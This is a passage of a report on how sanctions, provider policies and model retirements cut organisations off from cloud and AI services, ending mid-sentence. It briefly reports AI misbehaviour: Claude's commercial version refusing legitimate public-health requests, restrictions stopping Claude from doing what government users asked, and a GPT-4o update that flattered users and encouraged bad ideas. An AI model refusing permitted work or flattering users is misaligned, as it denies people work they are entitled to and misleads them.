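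The two statements are compatible because Khan lost his account while the court as a whole kept its service. It remains unclear who disabled the account, and whether Microsoft insisted on it or the court's own administrators acted first. Smith would not discuss the details, and the court declined to comment. Claims that Microsoft cut off the ICC therefore go beyond the evidence, but Smith's denial concerned the court and did not address Khan's account.

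Microsoft's lawyers later interpreted the sanctions differently, according to a German business magazine cited by heise online. They concluded that Microsoft only supplies a technical platform, so the customer must decide which of its employees may use it. On this interpretation, the ICC could have left Khan's account open because it is not an American organisation. The interpretation would protect a listed employee only if OFAC accepted it. Still, Microsoft reached it while the sanctions were in force, which suggests that its legal judgement mattered as much as the text of the order.

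By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 court officials, eight of them judges. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge who had once worked on the United Nations' sanctions programme, told The Guardian, in *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026), that she lost her credit cards and her Amazon and Google accounts. She could no longer book a hotel or a flight. The French judge Nicolas Guillou had similar losses, according to IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026).

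American companies probably had little choice about the accounts of people on the sanctions list. The Peruvian judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza described two cancellations that are harder to explain by law. Her Dutch bank withdrew her credit card, which she attributed to banks' fear of losing their relations with American companies. Her daughter, who lives on another continent and has no connection with the court, lost her Google accounts and her US visa. The US government decides who gets a visa, but a ban on serving the mother did not in itself oblige Google to close the daughter's accounts, and Google's reasons are not public.

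Despite these losses, the court continued its work, including its investigations, and American technology companies continued to do business with it. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the prosecutor's office slowed down in the first months because staff were unsure what they could do without breaching the sanctions. The office also spent time planning for a sudden withdrawal by Microsoft, and the court made backup copies of evidence.

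### The court's move to openDesk

On 31 October 2025, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office rather than wait for a wider cut-off. Its replacement is openDesk, a package of open-source programs for word processing, email, chat and video calls. ZenDiS, a company owned by the German state, develops the package for public bodies. The change affects about 1,800 workstations, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*.

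Besides replacing its office programs, the court sought suppliers in May 2026 to support its SUSE and Ubuntu operating systems and its Postgres databases, according to the ICC's *EOI 134930 SUSE, Ubuntu and Postgres Support Licences* (2026). All three are open-source products that several companies can maintain. By September the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan said the court was building a "buffer". It had also paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance.

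On 9 October 2026 the US government sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cripple "its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Quell's *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that the measures cut the court off from American technology companies and gave the companies six months to stop doing business with it.

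The licences that OFAC issued the same day were more permissive on technology. One lets companies maintain or wind down their dealings with the court until 7 April 2027. Another, General License 14, allows telecommunications, cloud services and enterprise software support, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary in Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). That licence has no end date, according to a Dutch newspaper report that the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026).

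Some later coverage overlooks this licence. Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish news-agency report from November, says that the new sanctions prevent the court from using Microsoft's office tools. This seems to conflict with General License 14 and with the reports that the court had already stopped using those tools. A cautious supplier might still withdraw, since the licence covers only "certain transactions", according to its title as reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026).

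As of early December 2026, American companies may legally supply the court with much of its software, but only with the permission of a government that wants to cripple it. OFAC can withdraw a general licence at any time. The State Department says the 180-day licence gives the court's member countries time to make progress on American concerns, so Washington is using the threat of a cut-off to bargain.

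Payments are the more urgent problem. The court's Dutch bank, ABN Amro, could face heavy American penalties if it keeps the court as a customer after April, Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions*. The EU could invoke its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. But IO+ doubts this would work, because a bank would rather pay a European fine than lose access to dollars. Three of the judges are suing the US government over their listings and the underlying order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

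Valtteri Vuorisalo, a visiting professor at King's College London, told the Finnish agency that replacing Microsoft's software and retraining staff draws considerable resources away from the court's main work. Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers who counted the world's AI data centres, added that European open-source office tools have had problems with quality and compatibility. Some German municipalities decided to leave Microsoft but reversed the decision because leaving proved too difficult. Lehdonvirta nonetheless thinks Europe should take the court's experience as a warning. According to his research group, about two-thirds of the Finnish public sector's digital services run on American clouds.

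### European sanctions and an Indian refinery

In the second case, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy on 18 July 2025 in a new round of measures against Russia, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. The company's refinery at Vadinar, in Gujarat, can process 400,000 barrels of crude oil a day. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its petrol stations, according to S&P Global (2025).

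Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost access to Outlook email, the messaging program Teams and company data they needed for daily work, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara turned to the Indian email company Rediff as a stopgap. Nayara complained that it had fully paid for its licences and that Microsoft had given no warning.

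Reports differ on when the suspension began. The Indian news agency PTI, in ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025), dates it to Monday 28 July. But the Delhi High Court took up Nayara's petition the same day, as Mishra reports in *Delhi HC to hear Nayara's plea for service restoration from Microsoft*. For PTI's date to be right, Nayara would have had to lose its email, instruct lawyers, file a petition and get it before a judge within one working day. Service more likely stopped a little earlier, after the EU listed Nayara on 18 July. The 28th is certain only as the date Nayara made its complaint public.

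The end of the suspension is better documented than its start. On 28 July the court issued notice, formally requiring Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored email, Teams and the other services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, shortly before the hearing. The outage therefore lasted between two and 12 days.

Nayara withdrew its petition once the services were back, as Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, although the company later said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour. The judge allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred but did not rule on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services, so the next Indian company in this position will have no precedent to rely on.

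An American firm had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer in India. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required this, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) describes the case the same way. The Indian government does not recognise other countries' unilateral sanctions. EU sanctions apply to companies based in the EU and business done there, so they applied to Microsoft's European subsidiaries, but Nayara bought its services from the Indian one. Microsoft may have had a reason to think EU law applied, for instance if European staff or servers supported the service, but it did not publish one. When it restored the services, it said only that it was in talks with the EU about "service continuity".

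There is no public estimate of the harm from the outage. Nayara had to cut back its refining that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* attributes the cutback to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

### Why Nayara stayed and the court left

Nayara could get its service back because Microsoft was free to restore it. No American law prohibited this, and Nayara's contract was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which an Indian judge could order to perform it. Microsoft also had a large Indian business to protect. The timing suggests that the petition led Microsoft to restore the service, although the talks with the EU may have contributed.

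The International Criminal Court had no comparable way to pressure Microsoft. The sanctions against the court came from the United States, Microsoft's home country, so a Dutch judge who ordered Microsoft to serve a sanctioned person would be asking the company to risk prosecution there. The Dutch government could only try persuasion. In December 2025 its ministers told parliament that they were talking to the court's suppliers to prevent over-compliance.

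Nayara lost its services across the company and needed them back that week, while the ICC lost one official's account and had time to prepare for something worse. The ICC announced its move to openDesk almost a year before the sanctions on the whole court. Most organisations would not have that much warning, and few have as good a reason to spend a year changing their software.

### What carries over to AI

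Both cases involved office software and cloud services, and reports on them do not mention the loss of an AI model. The closest example may be the judges' Google accounts, since closing one also ends signed-in use of Google's chatbot Gemini, but the judges described problems with cards, travel and shopping. Within three weeks of Trump's order, *Artificial Sanctions* (Thorne, 2025) raised the possible effects on the court's use of AI.

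The court could lose tools it uses to collect and review evidence. People can send evidence to the prosecutor's office through OTPLink, an online system that uses AI to help sort it. Staff review evidence in RelativityOne, a cloud product from a Chicago company, under a five-year contract signed in 2022. Microsoft has helped build the wider evidence platform. openDesk replaces none of these. General License 14 appears to let the American suppliers keep serving the court for now.

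Sanctions apply straightforwardly to a hosted AI model because they ban services to the listed person, whether or not any technology crosses a border. The June order against Anthropic relied on the doubtful idea that chatting with a model is an export. Sanctions also bind every American provider, so a listed customer could not switch to OpenAI or Google the way Anthropic's customers could in June. A French or Chinese provider could legally serve that customer, but it might refuse if it were as worried about its American business as Ibáñez Carranza's bank was.

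Nayara's case shows that access to a provider's services can depend on other governments as well as its home government. A provider that sells worldwide may apply the law of any large market in which it operates, so a refinery in Gujarat that used an American model to plan maintenance could lose access to the model because of a European Union decision.

A customer that loses access to a model keeps its files, unless it stored them with the provider, whereas Nayara's staff could not reach their own records. But a model is harder to replace than email. Proton Mail and Outlook exchange messages by the same standards, while a replacement model may give different answers to the same instructions, so the customer has to test its system again before trusting it. The court could also switch to an office package that a friendly government already owned and maintained, but no European government owns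 an equivalent of a frontier model.

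## Providers' own rules on who may use their AI and for what

Providers also turn customers away under their own contract terms, even when no sanctions or other government order requires it. Most customers accept these terms when they open an account. Only a very large customer, such as the US Defense Department, can expect to negotiate them.

### Usage policies and country lists

An AI provider's staff write its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model, and the list of countries where it offers its service. Some of these rules follow the law of the provider's home country, while others reflect the company's own view of what is dangerous or bad for its reputation or business.

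The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic enforces its policy on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and binds customers by contract. The training and safeguards work automatically, but the contract helps only if Anthropic learns of a breach. Providers enforce restrictions by country mainly by checking internet addresses, phone numbers and billing details, which determined users can often disguise.

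Providers have no standard notice period for changing their rules. A provider can change its list of supported countries without amending the contract. In its terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) limited use to the countries it "currently supports". If Anthropic dropped a country from the list, a customer there would breach the terms the next time it used the model.

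In late June 2024, OpenAI warned that from 9 July it would block traffic from unsupported countries to its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. China was unsupported, but developers there had been using the API. A Chinese start-up that had built an app on OpenAI's models had about two weeks to move to another model and test the app again. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's absence spurred the growth of models from Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Baidu.

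Anthropic already refused customers based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but some Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) closed this route by barring any organisation subject to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from such regions. The announcement gave no later start date.

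Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also said the subsidiaries could train rival models on Claude's answers and compete with American companies. The rule therefore protects Anthropic's business as well as national security.

The Decoder reported that the rule could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and mentioned the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore. If one of these subsidiaries made scheduling software for hospitals and employed only Singaporeans, it would lose Claude even if it had never broken the usage policy. Its staff could not fix this because they could not change who owns the company, and Singapore's government would have no formal say.

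The 50% test is clear, but the wider wording about control leaves Anthropic room for judgement. Rosneft owns just under half of Nayara, which would not meet the test on its own, but Anthropic might still decide that Nayara was under Russian control. The White House's later suspicion of SK Telecom likewise concerned its parent group's Chinese interests.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

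On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper and its partners in the investigation, +972 Magazine and Local Call, alleged that the unit stored and analysed vast volumes of intercepted civilian communications, according to Capacity (2025). Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

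Microsoft had already investigated its work for Israel's defence ministry that spring, after employees and the public raised concerns. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in the cloud services that the Israeli government bought from other suppliers.

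After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the matter again. The reviewers used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises not to read customers' content in such investigations. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that Microsoft's records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

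Business records can show how much storage a customer uses, but seldom whether it contains recordings of phone calls. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access. The promise of privacy that reassures hospitals and banks had also made it harder for Microsoft to notice a breach of its own rules. Without the leak to journalists, the May finding would probably have stood.

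On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The unit could have moved its recordings to the military's own servers or to another cloud company, and replaced the AI services with open-weight models. The Israeli government already had contracts with other cloud providers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, had asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their human-rights promises, and said neither gave a substantive answer. Microsoft's decision made the surveillance harder for a time, but Smith did not claim that the surveillance had stopped.

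The Palestinians whose calls the unit allegedly recorded had no contract with Microsoft and could not vote in the United States or the Netherlands. Most could not vote in Israel either. They could not have demanded the review, or appealed if Microsoft had again found nothing wrong.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was between a provider and its own government. It produced an unusually detailed public record because Anthropic sued. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

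The usage policy for the department was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply-chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats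 conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the label formal on 3 March, and the department then set a 180-day limit for removing Claude from its systems.

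Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a vendor should not add its own prohibitions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the label, also feared interference during an operation. He said that at a December meeting Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

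Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Before the department imposed the label, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to that use.

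Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. The company considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate pieces of information about a person, but AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. A promise to stay within the law offers little protection if the law does not cover such profiling.

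Anthropic also said that the department could buy another model, and Amodei offered to help with the switch. The company's lawyer later made the same argument in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and Lin found that it did not cover Anthropic. She noted that the day after the government issued the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government was also still discussing work on Mythos with Anthropic after calling it a threat.

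The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also examined how much control Anthropic had. Once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The two prohibitions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government eventually stopped arguing that the company might interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that it might tamper with the next version.

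That argument succeeded in Washington, where the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one, under a 2018 procurement security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its functions, even with good intentions. Anthropic had no kill switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department cannot use an old version forever.

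According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that the policy was purely contractual. Part of the explanation may be that agencies used different versions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The two prohibitions in the dispute applied to the department's own version.

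Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. CCIA likewise argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a technology industry association, so it has an interest in limiting the government's power over vendors.

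Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, saying that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court rules otherwise, the department can keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The government was expected to appeal against the California ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

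### Whether a state can accept a foreign company's veto

Hegseth's complaint would be more serious coming from a foreign government. The Pentagon could threaten to end all of Anthropic's federal business and to invoke a law that compels production. The Polish or South Korean defence ministry has far less leverage over an American company.

But Hegseth used the word "veto" for a prohibition the department could read before it signed. A government that dislikes such a condition can buy another model if a good one is available. Governments already accept similar conditions when they import weapons, since exporting countries often forbid resale without their consent. Those conditions, however, come from another government, which can negotiate them as part of a wider relationship, while a company can rewrite its policy after a change of management or bad publicity.

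States find it much harder to accept a supplier that can decide in the middle of an operation. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic was asking for something close to this power, at least for exceptions to its two prohibitions. Microsoft had it over the Israeli unit because the services ran on Microsoft's machines, but Anthropic did not have it over the Pentagon, whose copy of Claude would have kept running if the company had objected.

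The case against a foreign veto is therefore strongest for armed forces and emergency services that use a hosted model and have no substitute ready. It is weaker for a ministry that runs its own copy and knows the limits in advance, because the ministry would have time to look for another supplier.

A state has less room to negotiate over bans based on a company's ownership than over bans on particular uses. A government can promise not to use a model for mass surveillance, but a promise can't change the fact that a company on its territory has Chinese shareholders. The government could ask Anthropic for an exception, force a sale of the shares, or help the company find another model.

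### When refusal protects people

People under surveillance may see a provider's veto differently. *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026), by the American civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT, argues that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI surveillance. If they are right, a company's refusal can fill that gap until lawmakers act. Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza had even less protection, because they cannot vote in the state that was allegedly recording their calls.

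But Microsoft's refusal depended on journalists and their sources, who supplied the evidence, and on its own employees, who had already pressed it to investigate. If any of them had kept quiet, the same policy might have protected nobody. The provider was therefore not the only protection, even if nobody else could have switched off the service so quickly.

A provider can also drop its restrictions, or a rival can take the contract. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its military restrictions before it refused to drop the last two. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". One company's refusal stops a government from using AI for a given purpose only if the other suppliers also refuse or their models aren't good enough.

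Providers can also do harm by refusing requests. The public health officials whose requests Claude declined were doing legitimate work. Anthropic fixed that problem promptly, but a small foreign agency might wait longer for help. Providers could reduce this risk by publishing their reasons for a refusal and letting customers appeal to someone outside the company. People harmed by a customer's use of AI would also need a way to complain, since they have no account through which to appeal.

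Foreigners gain the least from the surveillance restriction that Anthropic defended. It prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, while the policy allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. The restriction would not protect a student in Lisbon whose messages ended up in an American intelligence database.

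## Model retirements and unannounced changes, and what outside tests can detect

Even a customer that breaks no rules and faces no sanctions will eventually lose the model it uses. Providers release new models every few months and withdraw old ones to free computing power. They can also change a model that is still in service, sometimes without telling anyone. A ministry that tested its benefits chatbot in March may be running a different model by October, and its staff may have no easy way to tell.

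### Names that stay the same while the model changes

A program that sends a question to a hosted model includes the model's name. The most precise names contain a date. For example, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is a snapshot, one fixed set of weights that OpenAI released in August 2024. A customer that asks for a snapshot should get the same weights until the provider retires it.

Other names are aliases, which point to whichever version the provider chooses. Google moved its alias gemini-flash-latest to a new model in January 2026 and again in May. OpenAI updated the model behind its alias chat-latest on 24 November and plans to do so regularly, according to its *Changelog*. Mistral AI, a French provider, says in its *Model lifecycle policy* that an alias can expose customers to "silent updates" in behaviour and price, and recommends a fixed version to anyone who needs precise control.

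Even a model name with a version number may not always lead to the same model. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 1 December it did the same with requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, after 29 days' notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes companies' announcements. Google announced these switches, but a customer that missed the notice might get no error message.

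A snapshot fixes the weights but not the filters, the system prompt or the software that runs the model. The operator can change a prompt within minutes, as xAI has done with its chatbot Grok. Changes can also be accidental. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three faults in its serving software that had made Claude's answers worse that August and September. One affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Users had complained for weeks, but Anthropic's routine tests had not detected the problem.

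### How much warning customers get

A provider normally announces a model's deprecation and stops serving the model on a later retirement date. OpenAI promises at least six months between announcement and retirement for most models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. Cloud companies that resell other providers' models have their own rules. Microsoft retires each model 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since 7 September 2026.

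| Service | Minimum notice for ordinary models | Notice for preview versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Sometimes only about 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No separate period |
| Google, Gemini API | No minimum in its release log; in 2026, from none to about 15 weeks | As little as 11 days in 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days | 30 days |
| AWS Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | No separate period |
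| Mistral AI | 6 months | 1 month |

OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI has also given less notice than it promises without citing such a reason. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027, giving customers three months instead of the promised six. GPT-5 customers got the full six months. Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period, but its customers get less time than they used to. They had six months to stop using Claude 2 in 2025, and have 60 days to stop using Claude Opus 4.5.

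Published dates can also mislead. On 18 September 2026 Google told customers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated, but six weeks later it deprecated two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. In July, users of these models had suddenly received a "no longer available" error, months before the published shutdown date. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several reported that their products had gone offline. Service then returned, so the outage was probably a mistake. Another user found no shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one Google page and a date of 20 October on another (*Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*). The pages covered two different Google services, which may have had different schedules.

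A local host can withdraw a model before the model's provider does. Anthropic does not plan to retire Claude Fable 5 before June 2027, but T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November 2026 as the model's last day on the German company's service. Core42's *Model Deprecations and Retirements* shows that the Abu Dhabi company also withdraws hosted models. Hosts can remove open models too. Phoeniqs' *Model Serving* lists the Swiss model Apertus-8B for removal in May 2026, under a policy of about 20 business days' notice, though customers could download the weights and run them elsewhere.

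The small print also affects countries that keep a second model ready in case of another shutdown like the one in June. On Bedrock, a customer may lose access to a model awaiting retirement after 15 days without using it. A government with such a model as its backup would have to run it regularly, or the backup might be unavailable in an emergency.

### The long retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and changed its behaviour in ChatGPT several times while keeping the name. An update on 25 April 2025 caused the model to flatter users and encourage bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

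The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model behaved slightly oddly, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI had the weights, the training records and millions of conversations, and still found the problem only after release.

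On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had a reason to replace the older model, which it said had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But the software writer Simon Willison pointed out that people who relied on GPT-4o for life advice could experience its sudden removal as a loss. After protests, OpenAI restored the model for paying users only. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

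OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. By then 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that its successor, GPT-5.2, had extra safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

Organisations could keep GPT-4o for longer, and how long depended mostly on where they had bought access and how much they paid. Until 3 April, business and education customers could use it in chatbots they had built in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Microsoft moved its standard customers from two older GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1 on 31 March, and scheduled the newest snapshot for retirement on 1 October. On OpenAI's own API, that snapshot runs until January 2027.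 A company that had trained its own version of one GPT-4o snapshot through Microsoft can use that version until October 2027.

### What a forced switch can cost

A newer model can be better overall but worse at a particular job. In May 2026, a company that runs telephone assistants in Romania reported this problem on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*. The company had spent thousands of hours testing one snapshot of a small voice model, which OpenAI planned to retire in July. The recommended replacement spoke worse Romanian and invented facts. In one test, it told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department, although the clinic's records listed none.

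OpenAI sold a better voice model at roughly three times the price, but the Romanian company said it could not afford that while competing with cheap Romanian labour. Another developer reported that the same replacement performed poorly in Portuguese. The Romanian company had a commercial interest in keeping the old model, and nobody else appears to have checked its transcripts. Still, a provider that tests a replacement mainly in English could easily miss problems in other languages.

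WebPlanning-AI, which makes voice-controlled planning software, published figures for a similar complaint in *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*. On its own test commands, the old model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, one successor about 75% and a later one at most 20%. The company had built its product around the old model's behavior, so the newer models were not necessarily worse at understanding speech, but the company would have to rebuild the product to use them.

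A replacement model may also be unavailable in the country where a user's data must stay. In August 2026 the developer of a Canadian family wellness app, whose data had to stay in Canada, found that the successors to Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to be available only through global, American or European data centres (*Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*). Google's notice set a deadline in October, but a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did not get processing inside Canada until 9 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

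All three complaints came from businesses. There seems to be no published account of how much money a model retirement has cost a ministry, a hospital system or any other public body, or of any wrong decisions it led to. The effects may be small, or the expense may be counted within ordinary IT budgets.

The rules for public-sector customers suggest that they have little time to switch models. In the separate cloud that Microsoft runs for the US government, agencies can test a replacement for only about 30 days before the old model retires (Microsoft). They can test it earlier in the commercial cloud, but an agency with confidential records may not be able to use those records there. A foreign ministry using a hosted model would also have to retest its prompts, documents and languages, and perhaps repeat a legal review, before the deadline.

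Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces users to migrate and deprives researchers of models they want to compare. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, because it takes seriously the possibility that models have interests. The company hopes to make old models available again but has set no date. Until they are available, a ministry cannot use the preserved weights to keep a service running or to investigate a decision that the old model influenced.

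### Early attempts to measure drift

Researchers call a gradual or unannounced change in a model's behaviour "drift". The best-known study of it is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. When asked whether 1,000 numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 also answered 5% of sensitive questions, down from 21%, and 10% of its programs ran without editing, down from 52%.

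Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had measured behaviour rather than ability. Its first draft had tested only prime numbers. When they added composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". Neither version could tell the two apart, and accuracy had appeared to collapse because the model's default guess had changed. The programs had failed largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code, and the study had not checked whether the code was correct.

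Chen and colleagues later added the composite numbers. Their central finding, that the same service behaved differently three months later, survived the criticism. A customer's software that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have failed in June even if the code itself was fine. The dispute does show that a large change in a score can have a trivial cause, so such tests need careful interpretation.

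### How many questions a test needs

A ministry can look for drift by putting a fixed set of questions to its chatbot at intervals and marking the answers. The set has to be large, because some variation comes from chance. Suppose the old version gets 90% of benefit questions right and the ministry wants to know if a new version has fallen to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With a separate random sample of questions for each version, the standard formula for the number of questions per version is:

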